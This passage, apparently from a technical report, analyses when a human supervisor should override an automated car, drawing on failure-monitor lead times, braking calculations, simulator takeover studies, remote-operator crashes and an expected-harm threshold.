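In tests on a highway where other cars cut in, the monitor gave an alarm before all 25 collisions, with a median lead time of 4.2 seconds. At an intersection with crossing and turning traffic, it gave an alarm before 98 of 99 collisions, with a median lead time of 2.8 seconds. An alarm based on time to collision (the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing) caught all 99 intersection collisions but gave only 1.1 seconds of warning, and it caught none on the highway.

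The longer lead times came with many false alarms. The researchers aimed for an alarm in no more than 5% of safe frames, but a highway run lasts more than 400 frames, and a single frame is enough to set off the alarm. Judging from the reported precision, the alarm sounded in about 42 of the 50 highway runs that ended safely and in 26 of the 33 safe intersection runs. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms at intersections to about 4 of the 33 safe runs, but the monitor then missed 35 of the 99 collisions.

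The highway result also calls for caution because the study labels a moment as dangerous only if a collision follows within three seconds. The median lead time was 4.2 seconds, so at least half of the warnings began while the car was still safe by that definition. Some of these warnings may be real predictions, but a monitor that sounds in 84% of safe runs will also produce some early warnings by chance.

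Cheng and colleagues then used the monitor's mistakes to choose new training scenarios. This raised the share of dangerous frames it caught from 49% to 56% on the highway and from 65% to 75% at the intersection. In one highway example, the retrained monitor gave about five seconds of warning before a collision that the original had not flagged.

Lead time also depends on which alarms the researchers count. Liang and colleagues measure it from the earliest alert within a fixed window before each failure, and count it as zero if there is no alert in that window. If an alarm sounds continuously from 2.5 seconds before a crash, its measured lead time is 1 second with a one-second window but 2.5 seconds with a three-second window, although the supervisor hears the same alarm.

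The table gives their results for DriveTransformer. Every row uses the same trained monitor, with a threshold that allows false alarms in up to 5% of safe frames. The last column shows roughly how much warning there was when an alert came, calculated as the average lead time divided by the share of failures with an alert.

| Window | Failures with an alert | Average lead time, counting missed failures as zero | Average lead time when there was an alert |
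|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 44% | 0.38 s | 0.86 s |
| 2 seconds | 50% | 0.70 s | 1.41 s |
| 3 seconds | 56% | 0.98 s | 1.77 s |

The average lead time more than doubles between the first row and the last, although the monitor does not improve. DriveTransformer's 0.70 seconds is therefore not directly comparable with Apollo's 4.2 seconds. The Apollo figure is a median, does not count missed collisions as zero and has no two-second limit. The driving systems and traffic situations also differ.

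A more useful measure for a supervisor is whether the alarm comes while braking can still prevent the crash. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated model-scale car in crossing traffic. Of 2,000 runs, 309 ended in a collision that braking could have prevented at some earlier point. They counted an alarm as timely only if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking would work.

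Their alarm uses a by-product of the car's planning software. At each step, the planner looks for the best path that keeps a safe distance from other vehicles. The calculation also produces a number, called a multiplier, for how strongly each safety limit is holding the plan back. When a car is heading straight for an obstacle, the simplest version is:

λ = max(0, a₁ − a₂)

Here λ is the multiplier, a₁ is the acceleration the car would choose without the obstacle, and a₂ is the greatest acceleration that keeps it safe. λ is zero when a₂ is at least a₁. When the car must brake hard to stay safe, a₂ is strongly negative and λ is large. A faster car at the same distance from the obstacle therefore has a higher λ.

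An alarm based on these multipliers gave timely warning of 213 of the 309 collisions, or 69%. A set of 15 alarms based on distance, closing speed and required braking gave timely warning of 146, or 47%. Neither method was in time for 78 collisions. All 78 still produced an alarm, and the best alarm was typically only 0.05 seconds too late. A test that counted any alarm before impact as a success could have missed these late warnings.

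Chahine and colleagues also repeated the 85 collisions in which only the multiplier alarm had sounded in time, with the car braking fully as soon as it sounded. The car avoided 82 of them. The researchers had not yet compared this with braking at times when no alarm sounded, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the alarm's timing.

### From the simulator to the road

These lead times may not carry over to real traffic. Vassilev and colleagues note that their simulator, CARLA, has simplified weather and that its images are not photorealistic. Its cameras also lack the motion blur that real ones have at speed. Cheng and colleagues used the same simulator, as did Liang and colleagues, so their monitors may have learned to recognise simulated errors that differ from those of a real car.

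Collisions were also far more common in these tests than on real roads. Apollo's test runs ended in a collision a third of the time on highways and three-quarters of the time at intersections, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false on ordinary trips. When Chahine and colleagues delayed their car's sensor readings by just a tenth of a second, the number of preventable collisions rose from 309 to 969. None of these experiments tested whether a person in the car would have enough time to act on the warning.

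Vassilev and colleagues recorded confidence in a real car, but only in two short tests, neither of which ended in an incident. A human drove towards a stop sign while another person stood partly in front of it. In the first test, the driver approached at 10 mph and slowed to about 5 mph. The detectors' average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres from the sign and stayed high until the car was about 12 metres away. At about 10 metres, it dropped from 0.85 to 0.15. It was back above 0.75 at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres.

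In the other test, at 25 mph, average confidence stayed close to zero from 39 metres to 19 metres, the distance needed for a comfortable stop, and the five detectors agreed almost completely. That stretch takes about 1.8 seconds at a constant speed. Confidence then rose sharply and passed 0.75 at about 13 metres, 6 metres too late. Someone watching only the score would have seen no sign of trouble while there was still time to brake gently.

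## Can a person do better than the system in the time left?

A supervisor who notices trouble still has to do better than the system would have. Two probabilities describe how an override is likely to turn out. The failed-rescue probability, h1, is the chance of a crash after an override when the system would have crashed without it. The induced-crash probability, h0, is the chance that an override causes a crash when the system would have avoided one. Both depend on who is overriding, what they do and how many seconds they have.

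### The last moment to brake

A car travelling at speed v with a deceleration of a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At its original speed it would cover that distance in v/2a seconds, so full braking has to begin at least that long before the predicted impact. The supervisor must decide earlier still, because of the time it takes to react:

latest decision (seconds before impact) = r + v / (2a)

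Here r is the time between deciding that something is wrong and braking fully.

Uber's test car in Tempe was travelling at about 20 m/s. Braking at 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²), it needed about 22 metres to stop, so full braking had to begin about 1.1 seconds before impact. If the operator needed 1.5 to 2.5 seconds to react, she had to decide between 2.6 and 3.6 seconds before impact. For almost all of that time, the software was switching its classification of the woman between "vehicle" and "other". It did not place her even partly in the car's lane until 1.5 seconds before impact, so an operator who waited for that prediction could not have braked before the car hit the woman.

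In Volvo's simulation, its disabled collision warning would have given 2.5 seconds' notice, which would have helped only a quick driver. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds would have started braking 20 metres from the woman, about two metres too short to stop, and reached her at about 22 km/h, unless the slower approach had given her time to walk clear. A driver who needed 2.5 seconds to react would not have slowed the car before reaching her.

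The same calculation gives the latest moments for other speeds, again with braking of 0.92 g.

| Speed | Full braking must begin | Latest decision, 1.5 s reaction | Latest decision, 2.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s before impact | 2.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 50 km/h | 0.8 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s |
| 72 km/h (20 m/s) | 1.1 s | 2.6 s | 3.6 s |
| 110 km/h | 1.7 s | 3.2 s | 4.2 s |

These are best cases, because they assume a dry road and full braking. Halving the braking force doubles the figures in the second column. With full braking, reaction time is more than half the total in every case except a 1.5-second reaction at 110 km/h. The monitor that Cheng and colleagues built for Apollo gave a median of 2.8 seconds' warning at intersections, which would leave a driver 0.3 to 1.3 seconds to brake after reacting. At 50 km/h, only a driver who reacts quickly would have enough time.

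Braking too late to prevent a collision can still reduce the harm. At 72 km/h (20 m/s), full braking that begins 0.8 seconds before the car would otherwise have hit lowers the collision speed to about 38 km/h. The injuries would probably be less severe, but this still counts as a failed rescue in h1.

### How people respond to a silent failure

In most takeover experiments, an alarm sounds and researchers time the driver's response, so the results are of little use for understanding silent failures, in which the driver also has to notice the problem. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a moving simulator of a Level 2 car and exposed each to six silent failures. Three involved hazards in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and a construction zone. The other three involved hazards that were hidden at first,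 such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or the object concealing it, came into view about ten seconds before the collision.

The researchers recorded a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. They analysed 218 of the 288 events. In 32 of these, or about 15%, the driver did nothing before impact. The mean time from takeover to collision was 1.1 seconds, so drivers typically let about nine of the ten seconds pass. If that mean counts the missed events as zero, as the minimum lead time of zero suggests, the drivers who did act took over about 1.3 seconds before the collision on average.

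That is just enough to stop from 72 km/h, and only if the driver immediately brakes fully. A 10% press of the pedal is a much weaker response. The standard deviation of lead times was also almost one second, so many drivers had far less time than the mean.

When the hazard was in plain view rather than hidden, drivers had about 1.1 seconds more lead time and about nine times the odds of taking over at all. Darkness cut lead time by about 0.6 seconds and the odds of a takeover by a factor of about 15. A supervisor is therefore least likely to act in time in conditions where cameras also tend to perform poorly.

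Wang and colleagues counted any takeover before impact as a success. The simulator paused as soon as the driver acted and then skipped the rest of the scene, so the study doesn't show how many drivers would have avoided the hazard or how many would have swerved into something else. Older experiments that Wang and colleagues review examined how well drivers took over. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later and handled the situation worse after a silent failure than when they had been driving manually. Louw and colleagues found that drivers occupied with another task responded more slowly to a lane-keeping failure and left their lane more often. A person who takes over suddenly is therefore likely to perform worse than if they had been driving manually throughout.

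### Can a display help?

The main purpose of the simulator study was to find out whether drivers would catch more silent failures if they could see what the system had detected and what it planned to do. Each driver had one of four displays on the windscreen:

- no extra information
- coloured boxes around the pedestrians, vehicles and signs that the system had detected
- a green line showing the planned path for the next three to five seconds
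- both the boxes and the line

During a silent failure, the display either showed no box around the hazard or drew the green line straight through the hazard. This gave the driver a clue, but only if the driver noticed the missing box or saw that the line conflicted with the hazard. The researchers left out numerical confidence scores because they expected the scores to overload drivers.

None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. But the boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own understanding of the situation, and drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over and did so earlier. Wang and colleagues conclude that displays help indirectly, by improving awareness, and report a significant indirect effect for all three displays in their statistical model.

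The support is weaker than it looks, because drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had braked in time or hit a pedestrian. Those who had braked in time had more reason to report that they had understood the scene, and the researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome may have influenced the ratings. The study was also small, with only 12 drivers per display, and had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. It therefore does not settle whether such displays prevent crashes.

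Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their awareness higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the path, perhaps because the combined display was too cluttered to read quickly.

### Attention, trust and skill

Attention tends to fade when a person watches a system that almost always works. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, notes that the monotony of supervising partly automated cars can cause attention fatigue. Supervising a good system could be very monotonous. In the institute's full study, *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger judged that Waymo's cars were, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, counting only crashes serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police. At an assumed average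 of 25 mph, that is one such crash in 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of full-time work. Close calls are certainly more common, but a supervisor could still go a very long time without seeing a serious failure.

The drivers in the simulator had an easier task. They had practised on one silent failure and then met six more in a single drive, so they had good reason to stay alert. They were also aged 23 to 42 and familiar with driver assistance. A less prepared driver on a quiet road might well miss more than 15% of failures.

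Overtrust means relying on the system more than its performance justifies. It can affect even a supervisor who is alert and watching the road, because that person may see a hazard and assume the car has seen it too. In a worrying example from the simulator study, drivers who could see the planned path rated their trust about 16 points higher than drivers with no display, and those who saw both the path and the boxes rated it about 21 points higher (ratings ranged from 0 to 91). The drivers gave these ratings after events in which the system had failed, and the extra trust did not come with significantly more takeovers. Wang and colleagues present the higher trust as a benefit of showing the plan, but a smooth green line can make a plan look competent even when it would take the car into a pedestrian.

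Undertrust is the opposite error, and it leads to unnecessary overrides. There is little evidence of how much harm this does. Wang and colleagues classed takeovers outside the six events as errors and then resumed the drive, so no driver faced the consequences of an unneeded override. Their night drives do show that distrust alone does not make people better supervisors. Drivers trusted the system less in the dark, and sensors on their arms and legs more often detected muscle activity in preparation for a movement, yet they took over less often and later. The paper's results show lower awareness at night, although its discussion attributes this readiness to heightened awareness.

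People may also lose driving skills that they rarely use. A supervisor may steer for only a few minutes a month, and those minutes may include the most difficult situations. Measuring this loss requires following people for months or years. Every participant in the simulator study had driven at least 5,000 km in the past year, so the results describe people in regular practice. Experience behind a real wheel also may not prepare remote drivers to judge a gap on a screen.

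### Supervising from a remote desk

A remote driver sees the road late because the video takes time to arrive, and the car responds late because the command takes time to travel back. Both delays add to the reaction time in the braking formula. If they total half a second, a car at 20 m/s travels another 10 metres before it begins to slow, and the driver must decide at least 3.1 to 4.1 seconds before impact, rather than 2.6 to 3.6. The delay varies on mobile connections, so a remote driver may not know how large it is at a given moment.

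A remote operator's view is also limited. Cameras may not show the slope of the ground or an object hidden in grass, and the operator cannot feel the car tilt or bump something. These problems probably contributed to a series of collisions involving Tesla's robotaxis.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Tesla's reports include five collisions while a remote operator was driving. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes the first three, based on Tesla's own accounts. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which relays a later Electrek article, reports that the other two appeared in NHTSA's September data.

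| Date and place | Why the operator was driving | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The system would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph (13 km/h) |
| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph (14 km/h) |
| May 2026, Houston | The car needed help leaving a dead-end road | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph (3 km/h) |
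| August 2026, Dallas | The car had stopped between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV | The SUV | About 0.4 mph (0.6 km/h) |
| August 2026, Austin | The car had to pass between a utility pole and a dumpster | The dumpster | About 1 mph (1.6 km/h) |

Tesla reported only property damage in the Houston crash and in both August crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the two earliest collisions happened with a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. The monitor's presence therefore did not stop the remote operator's mistake in time, even at 8 or 9 mph.

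These collisions are useful evidence about h0 because in at least three of the five, the car was probably not about to crash. It had stopped or would not move, and it crashed only after a person started to drive. The collisions aren't evidence about emergencies, though, because the operators were trying to free cars at low speed and had no reason to rush.

The crash reports also don't show how often remote driving goes wrong. A report exists only if there was a crash, so every remote intervention in the reports ended in a collision, as Electrek remarks. Tesla does not disclose the total number of interventions. Five collisions would be 1 in 100 if its remote operators had taken control 500 times, but 1 in 10,000 if they had done so 50,000 times.

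Waymo avoids most of this risk by leaving the steering to the software. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Ed Markey, who was investigating remote operations, the company wrote that it had not used remote driving. Its remote agents give advice that the car can reject. The one exception to this advisory role is a function that lets a specially trained agent move a stuck car forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said it had never used this function outside training.

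Remote assistants can also give wrong advice. According to Koopman's *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board describes a remote operator's mistake that contributed to a robotaxi driving past a school bus at an active stop. Assistants answer questions such as whether a car may pass a stopped school bus or whether a traffic light is red, and a wrong answer can cause a car that was correctly stopped to commit a traffic violation. A delayed signal matters less when the car is stationary than when it is moving, but the assistant still has to interpret the scene correctly from a remote location.

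### What average crash rates leave open

There is good evidence that at least one automated system drives more safely than people do on average. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. A simple count of reports would have been unfair to Waymo, because companies had to report even trivial contact, while drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of them. Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

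Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.25 to 0.40, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Crashes involving injury were 81% less frequent, partly because about half of the Waymo cars in the sample were empty. The advantage was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but this is based on only two crashes. The study excluded freeways, and its results may not apply to other companies.

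These figures are a strong argument against overriding a system like Waymo's for no particular reason. They don't show who would do better when something looks wrong, because nearly all the miles they cover were uneventful. Suppose 100 miles in every million are unusual enough to make a supervisor doubt the system. The totals in the table below match the study's rates, but the split between ordinary and doubtful miles is invented.

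| Crashes per million miles | In 999,900 ordinary miles | In 100 doubtful miles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.28 |
| Human driver | 3.96 | 0.10 | 4.06 |

In this example, the system is about three times as safe as a person overall but five times as likely to crash in the doubtful miles. Under a different division, it would be safer in both columns. The published totals fit both divisions equally well.

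The human rate also covers drivers who differ from the supervisor. Some were drunk, distracted or aggressive, so a sober professional may do better. But these drivers were already driving and had not spent the previous hours watching a machine. Waymo's rate doesn't measure software working alone either, since its driverless cars can request help from remote staff.

Comparing the same system with and without a supervisor in the car would be more useful. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that met the reporting standard, 25 happened during supervised driving. But Waymo publishes mileage only for cars with nobody in the driver's seat, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for supervised driving. They also attributed a crash to the automation if the supervisor had switched it off to make a last-moment avoidance manoeuvre. This is reasonable for counting crashes, but it groups crashes that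 the supervisor failed to prevent with crashes that the supervisor may have caused.

The cut-off for counting a crash can also hide the effect of a takeover. According to Senator Markey's office, Tesla attributes a crash to its driver-assistance software only if the software was active at impact or within the previous five seconds. NHTSA's order covers crashes in which automation was engaged within 30 seconds of the crash. If a driver took over eight seconds before a collision, Tesla's figures would not attribute the crash to the software, even if the software had created the danger.

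### What this means for h1 and h0

No study measures either probability directly, but the braking calculation shows that h1 rises quickly as the time left shrinks. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, supervisors' reaction times are spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, and everyone then brakes at 0.92 g. With 3.6 seconds left, everyone stops in time and h1 is close to zero. With 3 seconds left, only those who react within 1.9 seconds stop in time, so h1 is about 0.6. With 2.6 seconds or less, h1 is close to 1. A half-second signal delay would raise h1 at 3 seconds from about 0.6 to almost 1.

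Real values will change less abruptly. Some drivers will brake too gently even when they have enough time, and some late rescues will succeed because the driver steers around the hazard or it moves away. But a supervisor still cannot sensibly use one value of h1 for every situation, and half a second can matter more than any difference in skill.

The 32 simulator events in which drivers did nothing are not part of h1, because there was no override. A company that wants to know how many crashes its supervisors will prevent has to count these events, but they don't affect the odds for a supervisor who has already noticed the hazard and is deciding what to do.

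The evidence on h0 is weaker, but ordinary driving gives a rough baseline. At 4.06 crashes per million miles, an average human driver has about a one-in-a-million chance of a police-reported crash in a quarter of a mile. A calm takeover on a clear road might carry a similar risk. A sudden one is probably much more dangerous, since the car could be hit from behind if it brakes hard or enter another lane if it swerves. The Tesla collisions show that remote driving can cause crashes even without time pressure, though so far only at very low speeds. h0 therefore has to be estimated for a particular action, and the plausible range for an emergency manoeuvre may span several powers of ten.

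Acting early lowers h1 and probably h0, because the supervisor has time to brake gently and check the mirrors. But a supervisor who acts five seconds before a possible crash has less evidence of what the system will do, and is more likely to override it when it would have avoided the crash.

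## When does expected harm favour taking control?

An action's expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. This puts the benefit and the risk of an override on one scale. The rule is for the supervisor to take control when doing so has a lower expected harm than leaving the system in control.

### Deriving the threshold

Let L be the harm done by a crash, and p the failure probability. The expected harm of leaving the system alone is:

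pL

After an override, there are two ways to crash. The system may have been about to crash and the override fails to prevent it, which has probability p × h1. Or the system would have coped and the override causes a crash, which has probability (1 − p) × h0. Every override also has a fixed cost c, such as a delay or a jolt for the passengers. The expected harm of overriding is therefore:

[p·h1 + (1 − p)·h0]L + c

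Overriding is better when pL is greater than this. Dividing both sides by L and moving the terms in p to the left gives:

p(1 − h1 + h0) > h0 + c/L

The override threshold, p*, is the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

p* = (h0 + c/L) / (1 − h1 + h0)

Another way to write the condition is p(1 − h1) > (1 − p)h0 + c/L. The left side is the chance that the override prevents a crash. The right side is the chance that it causes one, plus the override's fixed harm as a fraction of the harm of a crash. If c/L is greater than 1 − h1, the threshold for p is above 100%, so no alarm can justify the override.

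*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a similar expected-value criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires each one's rates of missed failures and false alarms, the losses from wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. A designer can use this criterion to assign the job in advance, whereas the threshold p* applies to one moment on the road and so changes with the time left.

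### An early alarm and a late one

The table applies the rule to the alarm from the earlier example, which signals a real failure 1.8% of the time. In the early case, the supervisor has ample time and brakes steadily. In the late case, the supervisor has about a second to brake or steer, and grabs the wheel. All inputs are illustrative. A c/L of 0.0005 means a crash is 2,000 times as bad as the fixed cost of an override.

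| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Failed-rescue probability, h1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Induced-crash probability, h0 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Fixed cost, c/L | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Override threshold, p* | 0.4% | 34% |
| Crashes per 10,000 alarms if the supervisor never overrides | 180 | 180 |
| Crashes per 10,000 alarms if the supervisor always overrides | 74 | 653 |

The early alarm justifies slowing down, even though most such alarms are false. It does not justify grabbing the wheel a second before the possible impact, because that would prevent 18 of the 180 crashes and cause 491 new ones.

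The threshold rises because a late override is less likely to work and more likely to do damage. Changing only h1 would raise p* from 0.4% to 2.5%, and changing only h0 would raise it to 6.7%. The two changes together raise it to 34%.

A late fall in confidence can therefore be more alarming and less useful than an early one. Suppose the system's confidence collapses in the last second, and the chance of a crash rises to 20%. That is 11 times the chance after the earlier alarm, but it is below the threshold for taking control that late. In 10,000 such moments, leaving the system alone would result in 2,000 crashes, and taking the wheel would result in 2,200.

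The evidence for h0 is thin, so it matters how much these results depend on it. Slowing down early is better unless h0 is above about 1.2%, six times the value in the table. Grabbing the wheel late would be justified only if h0 were below about 0.13%, far less than the assumed 5%. The advice to slow down early is more sensitive to h0 than the advice against grabbing the wheel late, because h0 might plausibly exceed 1.2% when a supervisor brakes in dense traffic without checking the mirrors.

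The rule as written also treats all crashes as equally harmful, which understates the benefit of late braking. In the earlier example, late braking cut the collision speed from 72 km/h to about 38 km/h. If harm is proportional to the square of speed, the slower crash does about 28% as much harm. Multiplying the late h1 by 0.28 lowers the threshold from 34% to about 6%. An alarm that implies a 1.8% chance of a crash still falls below this threshold, but a 20% chance would now justify braking. The adjustment does not apply to a swerve that leaves the speed unchanged.

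### Looking again, and slowing down first

The supervisor can also wait for more information. Suppose the supervisor watches for another second after the early alarm. Suppose also that the scene still looks wrong in 90% of the cases in which the system would crash and in 10% of those in which it would not. If the scene still looks wrong, the chance of a crash rises from 1.8% to about 14%. If it looks fine, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

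The second look takes time, so suppose h1 rises to 0.6 and h0 to 0.01 while the supervisor watches. The next table gives the total expected harm of each policy, including the fixed harm of overrides, measured as a fraction of a crash.

| Policy | Expected harm per 10,000 alarms, in crashes |
|---|---|
| Never override | 180 |
| Look again, then override if the scene still looks wrong | 126 |
| Override at once | 79 |
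| Look again without losing any chance of a rescue, then override if the scene still looks wrong | 69 |

Waiting avoids most of the unneeded overrides, but in this example the lost time adds more expected harm than the extra information prevents. With h0 unchanged, waiting is better than overriding at once only if h1 rises from 0.3 to no more than about 0.36. The case for waiting is stronger when the first alarm is weaker. If the alarm had meant a 0.4% chance of a crash, looking again would have an expected harm of 36 crashes per 10,000 alarms, compared with 37 for overriding at once and 40 for never overriding. At that level, overriding and not overriding are almost equally good, and a second look is likely to decide between them.

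A partial intervention that carries little risk, such as slowing slightly, can reduce the expected harm of waiting. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 80 metres from a hazard. If the supervisor watches for a second without slowing, 60 metres remain, and full braking must begin within the next 1.9 seconds. If the supervisor slows the car by 2 m/s during that second, 61 metres remain, the car needs 18 metres to stop, and full braking must begin within the next 2.4 seconds. With reaction times spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, as in the earlier example, the extra half-second reduces h1 from about 0.6 to about 0.1.

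Easing off like this may bring the expected harm close to that in the last row of the table, which is about 10 crashes per 10,000 alarms lower than the harm of overriding at once. Easing off is therefore the better policy if slowing down itself adds less harm than about 10 crashes per 10,000 alarms. This seems plausible on an open road, but less so with a lorry close behind, or if the supervisor slows so often that other drivers start to overtake dangerously.

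When several acts are available, the supervisor should compare all of them, since each has its own h1, h0 and c. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) presents software that makes part of this comparison. The software forecasts the road and the driver's state a few seconds ahead, then estimates the expected utility of automated and manual driving, based on safety, comfort and travel time. When the car is likely to leave the conditions it was designed for, the software prompts the driver to take over if manual driving scores higher, and otherwise makes an emergency stop. It does not calculate the expected utility of stopping, so it could stop the car where continuing would be safer.

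*CARPAL*, a system by Huang, McGill and colleagues (2020), deals with the reverse problem of when software should take control from a human driver. It compares the expected utility of the driver's likely path with that of a backup plan. If the backup is better, the software takes over when both estimates are fairly certain, but only warns the driver when either is too uncertain. The researchers favour this caution because the driver may well do better than the backup, and because people accept human errors more readily than automated ones.

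A strict expected-harm rule would call for taking over whenever the backup looked better on average, regardless of the uncertainty around each average. The same rule can justify the warning if warning is treated as a third action that does little harm and gives the driver a chance to correct the problem. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much the warnings helped, because their numerical test allowed only taking over or doing nothing. Their recorded drives also contained no dangerous situations, so they created some by speeding up the driver's path by 20% or adding obstacles to the camera images.

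### How people decide

Models of how people actually decide to take over also compare gains with losses, but can weight them very differently. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked 315 people in China to rate the gain or loss from following or rejecting a car's suggestions on a scale from −10 to 10. The ends of the scale were reserved for extreme outcomes such as saving or losing a life. In one task, the car reached an intersection and suggested whether to avoid a possible oncoming vehicle. These are the average ratings, given on the assumption that the car was always right.

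| | Car suggests avoiding | Car suggests not avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Person avoids | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Person does not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

The model then allows for mistakes by the car. If the car is right with probability q, the perceived gain of a choice is q times its rating when the suggestion is right, plus (1 − q) times its rating when the opposite is true. If the car suggests not avoiding, avoiding anyway has the higher perceived gain only if the car's chance of being wrong is above 2.52 / 12.05, or about 21%.

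That threshold is more than 50 times the early p*. The ratings make an avoidable collision only about four times as bad as a needless delay (a difference of 9.53 points against 2.52), whereas the early example makes a crash 2,000 times as bad as the fixed harm of an override. People probably think a collision is much more than four times as bad as a delay, but a 21-point scale has no room for a ratio of 2,000 to 1. With these ratings, if the car is 90% accurate and suggests not avoiding, the model counts avoidance as a mistake. Yet there is a 10% chance that a vehicle is coming, so giving way is sensible on almost any realistic view of how bad a crash is.

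Zhang and colleagues also tested how time pressure affects these choices. Participants watched a simulated drive, heard the car's accuracy and suggestion, and pressed a key. With no time limit, 54 people took 3.5 seconds on average, and their choices gave 15.4% less perceived gain than the best strategy. In a second experiment with 54 people, the shortfall was 24.4% with a limit of 2.5 seconds, 38.4% with 1.5 seconds and 48.8% with 0.5 seconds. With less time, people followed the car's suggestion more often in the collision task, and chose the cautious option more often when deciding whether to overtake or which route to take.

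The ratings were compressed, so the size of each shortfall means little. The shift towards simple habits is more informative because it suggests that people stop weighing probabilities just where p* is changing fastest. The car also reported its accuracy to the participants, an advantage that most supervisors lack.

Trust is the main influence in another model, from Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*. It gives the probability that a driver leaves the car in control as:

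P(no takeover) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)), where V = b × rₛ + (1 − b) × r_f

Here b is the driver's belief that the car will cope, which depends on trust, and rₛ and r_f are the rewards if it copes or fails. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the researchers set these rewards at 3 and −9, and the reward for manual driving at zero. A driver who is 75% sure that the car will cope is then equally likely to take over or not. The probability of taking over changes gradually around that point, from about 95% when the driver is 50% sure to 14% when the driver is 90% sure.

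The model implies a threshold of 25%, which follows from rewards the researchers chose, not from measurements of what drivers consider acceptable. Setting the reward for manual driving at zero also leaves out the chance that the takeover itself goes wrong. The study did measure the effect of trust, by showing 100 people online videos of a car approaching pedestrians, obstacles and oncoming trucks and asking whether they would take over. A model that included trust matched their answers better than one that did not, with a log-likelihood of −359 against −447 (higher is better). People were less likely to take over when they trusted the car more, and more likely to do so for a pedestrian than for an obstacle or a truck.

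Trust can lead a supervisor away from p*, because it tends to grow each time the car handles a situation well. A hundred smooth trips may raise trust considerably, even though they are weak evidence of how the car will handle the row of cones ahead. Neither model of these decisions includes h1 or h0, so neither can show whether people raise their threshold as time runs out.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to estimating those two quantities. Its model predicts how well a driver will steer and brake in the first seconds after taking control. It allows for errors in judging distance, strong reactions to objects that approach quickly, and the delay between deciding and acting, and it adjusts all three to the individual driver during the takeover. In a study with 41 people, it predicted more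 of the dangerous takeovers, and predicted them earlier, than versions that did not adjust. But the adjustments depend on how the driver uses the controls, so they come too late to inform the decision to take over.

### Can the planner supply the risk?

The planning software in many automated cars already estimates the risk of each path. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the expected severity of a collision. Its method weights the severity of each possible collision by its probability, across every position, heading and speed that the other vehicle might have. The result therefore corresponds to pL rather than p. Because severity can depend on speed and on which parts of the vehicles collide, this estimate distinguishes a scrape from a head-on crash better than a single value of L does.

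The method represents each vehicle as a row of overlapping circles, which makes the calculation fast enough to use while driving. The circles cover slightly more than the vehicle's real outline, so the estimated collision probability is never too low for the uncertainties given to the software. Overestimating the risk is acceptable in a planner, where it adds a little distance from other vehicles, but it can lead a supervisor to override when leaving the system alone would be better. This could happen, for example, if the true chance of a crash is 0.2% and the estimate is 0.6%.

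More seriously, the estimate leaves out hazards the system has not detected, so it may be close to zero when the supervisor is most needed.

### A probability the supervisor does not have

The main objection to the rule is that the supervisor does not know p. Even the chance of failure after the earlier alarm could be anywhere from 0.6% to 5.7%. A precise threshold seems of little use without a probability to compare it with.

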